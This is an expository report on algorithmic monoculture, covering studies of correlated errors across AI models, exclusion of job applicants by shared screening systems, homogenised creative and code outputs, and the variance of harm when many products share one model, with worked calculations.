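Improving one company's system did little to help the people whom every company's system failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every case where a company's system became at least half a percentage point more accurate from one year to the next. On average, 27% of the errors the system could have corrected were shared by both competitors, but only 10% of the errors it did correct were shared. On one dataset, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 78 errors that all three systems had made, but it also made 78 new errors on texts that the other two already got wrong.

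In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the same independence baseline to real job applicants. Their data covered about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the screening company pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and small classifiers (not language models) use the results to decide whether to recommend them for each position. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have got none. That comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but when the researchers used each position's actual rate, they still found more people with no recommendation than independence would predict, for every number of applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

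Very few of these applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, but the models shared their input. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days. A count of shared base models would not detect this kind of dependence.

The researchers also checked whether independence is a realistic baseline for ordinary hiring. They used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. The baseline accurately predicted how often every company ignored the same invented applicant. But Kline and colleagues designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. Employers might all reject the same real applicant more often than the baseline predicts, even if they share no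 software.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate language models will agree on most questions just because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They used the published answers of over 350 models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

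| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The percentages are lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models from the same company 6.6 points more often, with the other characteristics held constant. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Competing companies' models may therefore make increasingly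 similar mistakes as they improve, even if the companies share nothing directly.

In one especially odd pair on HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Comparing errors could help an assessor spot an undisclosed connection, such as the one between Composer 2 and Kimi, but it can't show what the connection is.

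The same team simulated how this similarity could affect job applicants. They had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In the simulation, all the firms advertise the same job, and each uses a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all 20 firms had used the same model, it would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same people.

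Exclusion was somewhat higher when each firm used the latest model from one of the five companies than when each used a model picked at random from all 20. This increase was small compared with the increase when every firm used the same model, so using several models still reduced exclusion considerably.

But 0.3% is a strange standard for hiring, because it is the rate we would expect if firms ignored the CVs and chose people at random. If every firm could perfectly identify the best applicants for this job, they would all interview the same 25% and exclude the other 75%. The 20% therefore includes people the models correctly rated as unsuitable as well as people they misjudged. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason. Hedden and Raghavan are sceptical that the correlation leaves applicants worse off overall.

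*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found real similarity between them, but they rarely all failed the same person. This milder finding about exclusion is compatible with the hiring simulation, because exclusion also depends on how many people each system rejects, and the simulated firms rejected three quarters. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions, so two companies that prompt the same base model differently may fail somewhat different people.

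People also make the same mistakes as each other, so some researchers compare models with humans instead of with chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3, but these figures come from earlier research, so the questions may not have been comparable.

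Toups and colleagues found the opposite in medicine. They compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' outcomes were more alike than the models'. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often than that. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. An assessor who looked only at the overall figures would have missed the models' excess of joint failures on the darkest skin.

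### How much a second model helps

Organisations often use one model to check another, and a shared mistake is the one kind that the check can't catch. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are both wrong:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. For error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance overlap is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and the square root is about 0.065. Each 0.1 of correlation therefore adds about 0.65 percentage points:

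| Correlation | Both models wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation between the two models' errors can't exceed 0.69 here, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Even if each model's error rate stays fixed, the rate at which both are wrong can vary tenfold, so published accuracy figures for each model are little help in predicting how well the two would work together.

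Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowers the correlation. They gave pairs of models the same statements to judge, using 15 open-weight models from five families, and read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error, which is how often both models accepted a false statement, fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the joint error was slightly higher across families than within them, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

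Much of this follows from the formula. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, chance alone makes them both wrong 4% of the time, whatever families they come from. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured improvement was smaller, partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Joint errors for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An organisation would usually gain more by finding an accurate second model than by insisting on a different family. The correlation matters relatively more when both models are very accurate, because they would then rarely both be wrong by chance.

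*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of any two models on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of a few extreme questions. Pairs from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other pairs.

Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out how often three or more models all fail. Suppose three models answer four questions. The first gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, the second gets 1 and 3 wrong, and the third gets 1 and 4 wrong. Each model is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong on one question in four, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every correlation is zero. But all three fail on question 1, which is 25% of the questions instead of the 12.5%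 expected if all three models' errors were independent.

Real models can also fail together more often than their average pairwise correlation suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of tests and were all wrong on 3.3% of the questions. In a standard statistical model, the correlation would have to be 0.88 to produce that many joint failures. The gap remained when only one model from each company was included.

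Correlated errors also limit what an organisation can gain by letting several models vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

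The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the majority vote beat 11 of them. If 15 models with that average had made independent errors on equally hard questions, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user without an answer key can't tell which one. Counting the weakest models equally with the strongest also lowered the vote's accuracy, so correlated errors are probably not the only reason it lost to Gemini.

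### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Some overlap would occur even if the models had nothing in common. Suppose three systems each handle the same 1,000 cases. Half of the cases are easy, and every system gets them right. On the other half, each system has a 40% chance of error, independently of the others. Each system is therefore wrong on 20% of all cases, and the usual baseline is 0.2³ × 1,000 = 8 joint failures. The actual number will be about 0.4³ × 500 = 32, so the homogenisation ratio is about 4 even though the systems share only the cases.

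Models can also choose some wrong answers more often than others. Kim and colleagues' figure of 33% for HELM assumes that models pick evenly among the three wrong options. If 75% of the models that get a question wrong pick one option, and 12.5% pick each of the other two, two of these models choosing independently will agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, which is almost the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. They note that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and that accurate models may choose these more often.

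Some joint failures result from flaws in the test. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models missed, one required a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of legal doctrine.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from both of Kim's leaderboards to see how much difficulty matters. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Jo and colleagues used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, to estimate the chance that a model handles a question correctly:

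probability of being right = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. For multiple-choice questions, they treated each answer option as a separate item, which allows for tempting wrong answers. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated across models.

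When Jo and colleagues treated all items as equally difficult, they found strong correlations, as earlier research had. When they allowed difficulty to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Much of the apparent monoculture therefore depended on the baseline's assumption of equal difficulty.

However, the researchers estimate difficulty from the same models they are testing. If ten identical copies of one model take a 100-question test and all miss the same 20 questions, the researchers will estimate that those 20 are extremely hard and the other 80 extremely easy. These estimates account for every error, so the researchers will find no excess correlation, even though the models are identical. If other models also take the test and answer many of the 20 correctly, the estimated difficulty of those questions falls, and the copies' shared errors show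 up as excess correlation.

Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlation almost disappeared, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. They repeated the test with 57 simple models that predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which seemed unrelated until the analysis included other types of model. Little excess correlation could therefore mean either that the models are varied or that they are all so similar that the analysis has no different models to compare them with.

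Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of answers as independent, which would make monoculture impossible to detect. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what kinds of agreement to treat as normal. If all models do poorly on legal questions because they trained on the same web pages, one researcher could reasonably treat their shared errors as a sign that the questions are hard, while another could treat them as monoculture.

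On HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't decide between the two explanations. On Hugging Face, which has a more varied set of models, they concluded that some monoculture exists. The models there fell into two clusters, which corresponded better to developer and model family than to subject strengths.

Toups and colleagues found in 2023 that the difficulty of the cases explained part of the overlap in the models' errors. When both dermatologists had diagnosed a lesion correctly, the two AI models failed together as often as they would if their errors were independent. But all three commercial systems failed on some photographs of faces whose expressions most people agreed on. Difficulty alone could explain the commercial results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues considered quite extreme. They also argued that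 difficulty depends on who is attempting the task. A photograph may be hard for every current model only because the models learned from similar data.

### What an assessor can conclude

An assessor doesn't need to settle this dispute to report how many people are failed by every available product. If all the speech-recognition products on the market misunderstand the same 1% of a representative group of users, those users have no working alternative, whether the cause is a shared base model or unclear speech. The assessor needs real products, typical cases and correct answers, but no baseline. In hiring, correct answers are hard to get, and a count of applicants whom everyone rejected will include some who were unsuitable.

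The dispute does matter if the assessor wants to claim that more varied models would help. To test this, the assessor can compare pairs of products that share a component with pairs that don't, on the same cases and at similar accuracy. Both groups then face the same hard cases, so difficulty is less likely to explain any difference between them. Kim and colleagues' estimates for shared companies and architectures are of this kind. They range from about 2 to 8 percentage points, much less than the 27-point gap between 60% and 33%. This suggests that known shared components explain only a modest part of the overlap on those tests. The comparison would miss the effect of anything that all the models share, such as public web text.

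Jo and colleagues recommend including models from varied sources and repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines. An assessor can be fairly confident in an excess correlation that appears with every baseline. If it appears with only one, the assessor should say which assumption it depends on and look for a pattern that explains it, such as the clusters on Hugging Face.

To judge whether a second model would be a good safeguard, an assessor can test both models on the same cases and count how many of the first model's errors the second avoids. This count will be more informative than the names of the companies or the average correlation between their models. The assessor should also test the products as deployed, including their prompts, because prompts can change which cases the products get wrong.

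Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for cases where nobody has the correct answers. The assessor gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without an answer key, this check could confirm a rate of at least 2% to 11%. The check finds nothing if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. It therefore gives a minimum for shared errors, and a result of zero doesn't mean there are none.

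## Harms that appear only across many users of the same model

A shared model can cause harms that no single user can see. An employer can check whether its hiring software picks good applicants, but not whether employers as a whole now hire worse people. Similarly, a writer can check whether a chatbot has improved a story, but not whether everyone's stories have become more alike. These harms can occur even if the model doesn't malfunction and every individual use passes its own review.

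### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate. Staff at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the vendor sells both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

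Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Say that each wrongly ordered pair divides the probability by 2 for the staff and by 2.15 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. On average, this firm's hire is worth:

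| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | $124,100 | $123,000 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $127,200 | $123,300 |

Each firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then averages $123,300, less than the $124,100 each would have averaged if both had relied on their staff. An assessor at either firm could correctly report that the algorithm improves that firm's hiring.

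The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person. If the firms rely on their own staff, the second firm judges the candidates independently and may hire the person the first firm missed. In this example, both firms pass over the best candidate 12.9% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% of the time with their own staff.

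Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm hiring second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down everyone's journey. Earlier warnings about monoculture concerned rare shocks, such as a change in the economy that makes every lender's model fail at once. This harm occurs in ordinary conditions, so people may not notice it.

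The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. In one example with two firms, total value falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, sharing it is better. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. The theorem shows that the harm is possible, but an assessor would need evidence about a particular market to say it occurs there.

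The advantage of independent judgements can be much larger with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which every applicant has a true value, but firms see only a score equal to that value plus a random error. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The model covers two cases, one in which all firms share the same score for each applicant and one in which each firm has its own.

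For example, suppose applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scoring errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. If the firms share a score, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of getting a job equals their true value, so it is 75% for someone at 0.75 and 25% for someone at 0.25. If a very large number of firms score applicants separately, nearly everyone receives at least one score with an error close to +0.5. Each applicant's highest score is then about 0.5 above their true value, so ranking applicants by their highest score puts them in almost exactly the right order. Since one offer is enough to get a job, the applicant at 0.75 almost certainly gets one and the applicant at 0.25 almost certainly doesn't.

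No single firm has become better at judging applicants. With enough firms, the result holds even if each firm's own scores are much less accurate than the shared algorithm's, provided that very large errors are rare. If they are common, a person's highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that, in that case, many independent firms would do no better than choosing at random.

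### Whether a shared algorithm shuts people out

The best-known objection to monoculture concerns its effect on applicants. Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, which comes from a 2016 book by O'Neil. One employer after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

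Creel and Hellman argued on philosophical grounds in 2022 that an arbitrary hiring test wrongs applicants when most employers use it, but not merely because it is arbitrary. If one employer's software rejects everyone who went to a certain college, for no good reason, the employer mainly harms itself, and the applicants can try elsewhere. But if most employers use that software, the same people lose access to an important part of life. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary test lacks. Even a test that serves employers' interests may not be justified if it excludes people this widely. An algorithm can also satisfy the usual measures of fairness by treating demographic groups equally and still misjudge the same individuals everywhere it is used.

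Peng and Garg reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill all of them, ten will go without, whatever software the employers use. When firms share a score, the cutoff falls until they have filled their positions. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by all. Hedden and Raghavan point out that once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the runner-up tops the same list for the next firm.

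They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C is left jobless in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings:

| Firm 1 hires | Rankings for firm 1 | Rankings for firm 2 that leave C jobless | Pairs that leave C jobless |
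|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (those with B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (those with A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C is jobless in 12 of the 36 pairs, the same one-third chance as before. A second algorithm gives C another opportunity to be rated highly, but it gives A and B one too.

The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose that the 100 people competing for 90 jobs include a minority group of ten. A single algorithm leaves the entire group jobless only if it ranks all ten at the bottom. Ninety separate algorithms could exclude the group without any of them doing this, because even a person whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that whether a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every one is extremely biased against some group,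 a single algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If none is that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group.

This answers the claim that sharing an algorithm leaves more people jobless, but not the worry about *who* is left jobless. Peng and Garg's results support that worry, since a shared score is more likely to exclude people whom well-informed firms would have hired. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes one way this could happen, in which a small group of qualified people is missing from the data that every employer's model learned from.

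Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a particular group, and three employers train their models on the same 1,000 records. The chance that none of the records comes from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. All three models may then reject everyone in the group, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants. If each employer had its own 1,000 records, the chance that all three sets lacked the group would be 0.37³, or about 5%. Retraining on the same records with a different random seed can't supply the missing information, although Cohen and colleagues show that it can reduce shared mistakes caused by randomness in training. Other applicants would fill the jobs, so the unemployment figures would show nothing unusual.

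A shared algorithm might also prolong exclusion by leaving the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can be just as rigid. If firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is still jobless.

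Another objection is that a shared algorithm takes away people's control over their prospects. With separate algorithms, a rejected applicant can improve their application and try the next firm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can also reward things people can change, such as their education. Separate algorithms also favour people who can afford to apply more often. Peng and Garg note that American students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared college application system, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In their model, extra applications help when colleges judge separately but make no difference when they share a score.

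The opposite complaint is that a single algorithm encourages gaming because it gives people only one target. That is a real risk, but an applicant facing many algorithms may also find it worthwhile to game just one. Such considerations count both for and against using a single algorithm, and Hedden and Raghavan don't think they settle the question.

Some applicants gain from monoculture. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who gets an offer under a shared score gets one from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. A shared score makes some strong applicants more likely to get the job they most want but less likely to get any job.

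### Where places are not fixed

The fixed-jobs reply fails when one person's success doesn't use up a place or when nothing limits the number of successes. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards. Every jury can name the same person best actor, so juries that share a ranking will honour fewer actors. Similarly, one person can attend many job interviews, which is why 75% of applicants in the simulation by Kim and colleagues got no interviews when all the firms used one model. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that, apart from the practice and encouragement, an interview has little value to someone who doesn't get the job.

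Reading medical scans differs even more from Hedden and Raghavan's hiring example, because a missed diagnosis does not benefit another patient the way a rejection benefits another applicant. Suppose that each hospital's software misses a disease in 10% of the patients who have it. If a patient with the disease goes to three hospitals whose software makes independent mistakes, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the three hospitals use the same software on the same scan, the chance is 10%. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because these fields have a different structure. They expect lending and college admissions to resemble hiring, since lenders have limited money and colleges have limited places.

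An assessor can therefore begin by asking whether the number of people left out is fixed. If it is, the main concern is whether the wrong people are being left out. If it isn't, sharing a model can increase that number, as critics of monoculture feared.

### What independent judgements add

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion or loss of control. They accept that separate algorithms choose better people than a single algorithm of the same quality, but they think Peng and Garg's model exaggerates the difference, because real recruiters and algorithms don't make independent mistakes. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents. Firms can also choose whether to use the shared algorithm, and a firm that looks for other information can hire good people its rivals have overlooked. Hedden and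 Raghavan cite a proof that, when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible. That still allows a considerable loss, although they expect it to be much smaller in most cases.

A single algorithm can also combine the information that separate ones would have used. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates and compared an ordinary shared score, a separate score for each firm, and a shared score that averaged all the separate ones. The averaged score led to the best hires, the separate scores led to slightly worse ones, and the ordinary shared score led to the worst. In Cohen's example, combining the three employers' records into one set of 3,000 would reduce the chance of missing the small group to about 5%, even if all three then used the same model.

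The harm comes less from sharing a model than from discarding the information in individual recruiters' judgements. But a vendor that replaces the judgement of a thousand recruiters doesn't usually collect their opinions first, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that doing so might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Their strongest objection to monoculture is about what people learn over time. Suppose the first few recruiters who see a candidate's profile on a hiring platform happen to scroll past it. The platform may then rate the candidate as weak and stop showing the profile, so it never collects the data that could correct the rating. With several separate platforms, at least one might give the candidate a better start.

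Hedden and Raghavan model a series of people who each choose between two options. Each option succeeds with an unknown probability, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to fail early on, everyone may abandon it for good. Dividing people into groups that can't see each other's results gives each group its own chance to discover the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single group is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better.

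Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms with separate information did better than firms that shared the same information. Firms made the best hires of all when they shared everything the separate firms had known at the start. Real platforms also reduce the problem by deliberately showing some results they don't expect to be the best.

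### Stories and answers that become more alike

When many people get their ideas from the same model, they can end up exploring fewer options between them. Suppose a scientific problem has ten plausible solutions, exactly one of which works, and 100 teams each pick one at random. Each team has a 10% chance of success, but between them the teams will almost certainly try all ten. Now suppose every team asks the same AI model and tries the solution it recommends, which is the one most likely to work and has a 30% chance of doing so. Each team's chance has tripled, so a review of any one team would find that the model had helped. But the chance that at least one team solves the problem has fallen from nearly 100% to 30%.

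Doshi and Hauser reported an early experimental result of this kind in 2024. Writers who could use ideas from an AI model wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to each other. A publisher choosing a single story would see the improvement but not the loss of variety, which is noticeable only across the whole collection.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied models' answers to a wide range of real questions. According to the summary in *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), a single model kept repeating itself, and different models gave similar answers. Switching to another company's model may therefore restore less variety than a user expects.

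Peter and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to providers' post-training. Some of it is intentional, since post-training should reduce toxic and false answers. A measure of overall variety can't distinguish this from the loss of useful ideas, so Peter and colleagues compared how often models mentioned particular climate solutions before and after post-training. They asked models from eight open families for promising responses to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They also found that a model specialised in climate questions can help preserve a wider range of solutions.

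These studies measure what models write, but people can reject, edit or combine a model's suggestions, so similar suggestions don't always lead to similar finished work.

### Similar code, different approaches

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Its title refers to the number 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel that programmers often use as a random seed. Among programs that set a seed, about 42% used 42 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 91.9% did by May 2026.

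The study compared the programs' literal text, such as variable names, and used an AI model to identify programs with similar purposes and methods even when their text differed. After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest became more alike in their text, but the study found no significant change in their approach. Much of the convergence was in routine tasks such as loading data and drawing charts. The programs' use of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

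A likely explanation is that programmers tell the assistant which method they want and leave the details to it. If so, the approaches could converge too once people let the assistant choose the method. There is already a hint of this in the data, since contests with more signs of AI-written code had programs that were slightly more alike in approach as well as in text. The effect on approach was about half as large. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating each other, which gives them a reason to try something different. Programmers at an ordinary company may have no such reason.

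Using 42 as a random seed is usually harmless, and shared conventions can make code easier to read, but a shared default with a security flaw would be harmful. Reviewers normally check whether a suggestion is correct and safe for the person who receives it, so they would have to ask separately what happens if thousands of people accept it.

### Research agents that vary their methods

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested AI agents that choose their own method. In an earlier study, 73 research teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and had reached very different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran each agent 20 times, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

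The 20 runs varied more than would be expected if the agents defaulted to a single method. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates from different statistical models, Codex produced 359, and the human teams produced 342. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans', but no agent's statistical model exactly matched any of the humans'.

However, the number of estimates overstates the agents' variety. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared pairs of statistical models by calculating what share of the choices found in either model appeared in both. For a typical pair, this was about 45% among the humans and within Claude Code, but 70% within Codex. Both agents also used a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. If most researchers used these agents, the field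 could produce more analyses than before and still neglect Eastern Europe.

Varied methods don't guarantee independent conclusions either. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs declaring support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. A group of researchers who gave Claude Code similarly slanted instructions could therefore reach the same conclusion by different methods, which would make it look better supported than it was.

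### Markets that spread demand out again

Sometimes the people and firms around a model react to the sameness and reduce it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each had to find a lorry company, or carrier, for one load a day. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each of the 20 carriers had limited capacity and raised its prices if it turned loads away, and customers left ratings.

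In the main version, which used OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier first on the opening day. The choice was reasonable for each agent, since the favourite tended to have a low price and a good record, but one carrier couldn't serve them all. Models from all three companies also favoured the same carrier when given the same options.

This concentration then partly reversed. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day, but only 42% of recent first choices by the end of the month. Full carriers turned loads away, rising prices discouraged further requests, and some agents tried new carriers with no ratings yet. The correction was expensive for shippers, since the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and their average gain per load halved. It was also incomplete, since random choice would have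 given the top three carriers only 18%. In some runs, most demand stayed with a few carriers.

Ezaki and colleagues tried several remedies. Dividing the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect, as one would expect if the models tend to choose the same carriers. Telling the agents how much capacity each carrier had left worked much better, reducing the top three carriers' final share from 46% (the average over a larger set of runs) to 29% and doubling the shippers' gain. Showing each agent ten carriers or fewer made demand much less concentrated with OpenAI's model, while with Anthropic's, demand ended up fairly spread out however many carriers the agents saw.

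The first-day pile-up is probably close to a worst case, because all the agents had nearly identical instructions, whereas real companies would have different contracts and priorities. The carriers' reliability also had no effect on whether loads arrived, and the carriers never tried to attract the agents' attention. Even so, tests of the model alone can't show how much harm shared preferences will do, because in the simulation the same model left demand concentrated or spread it out depending on what the platform told the agents.

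## What happens when a shared model fails or is withdrawn

Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average, 10 will have it, whether they run on 1,000 separate models or all on one. With separate models, the actual number will nearly always be fairly close to 10, while with a single model it will be either 0 or 1,000. An assessor who adds up the expected harm from each product will get the same total either way.

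### The spread of outcomes

We can measure the difference by counting each product as 1 if it has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one count, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The variances of independent counts add up, so the total for 1,000 separate models has a variance of 9.9. Its standard deviation is the square root of that, or about 3. If all the products share one model, the total is 1,000 times a single count, so its standard deviation is 1,000 × √0.0099, or about 100.

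More generally, suppose that m independent models each serve an equal share of N products, and that each model has the flaw with probability p. Then:

standard deviation = N × √(p(1 − p) / m)

| Independent models | Average number of flawed products | Standard deviation | Chance that no product is flawed | Chance that 200 or more are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% | practically zero |
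| 5 | 10 | 44.5 | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

If 1,000 products all use one model, and that model has a 1% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that every product has the flaw. Spreading the products across five models, each with an independent 1% chance of being flawed, makes it more likely that some products have a flaw but reduces the chance that all of them do to one in ten billion.

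When many products fail at once, help runs out, so 1,000 flawed products often do more than 100 times as much harm as 10. The average alone is therefore not enough for a decision. If other suppliers can take over only 100 products at short notice, for example, the average number left without a replacement is almost zero with separate models, 5.1 with five models and 9 with one.

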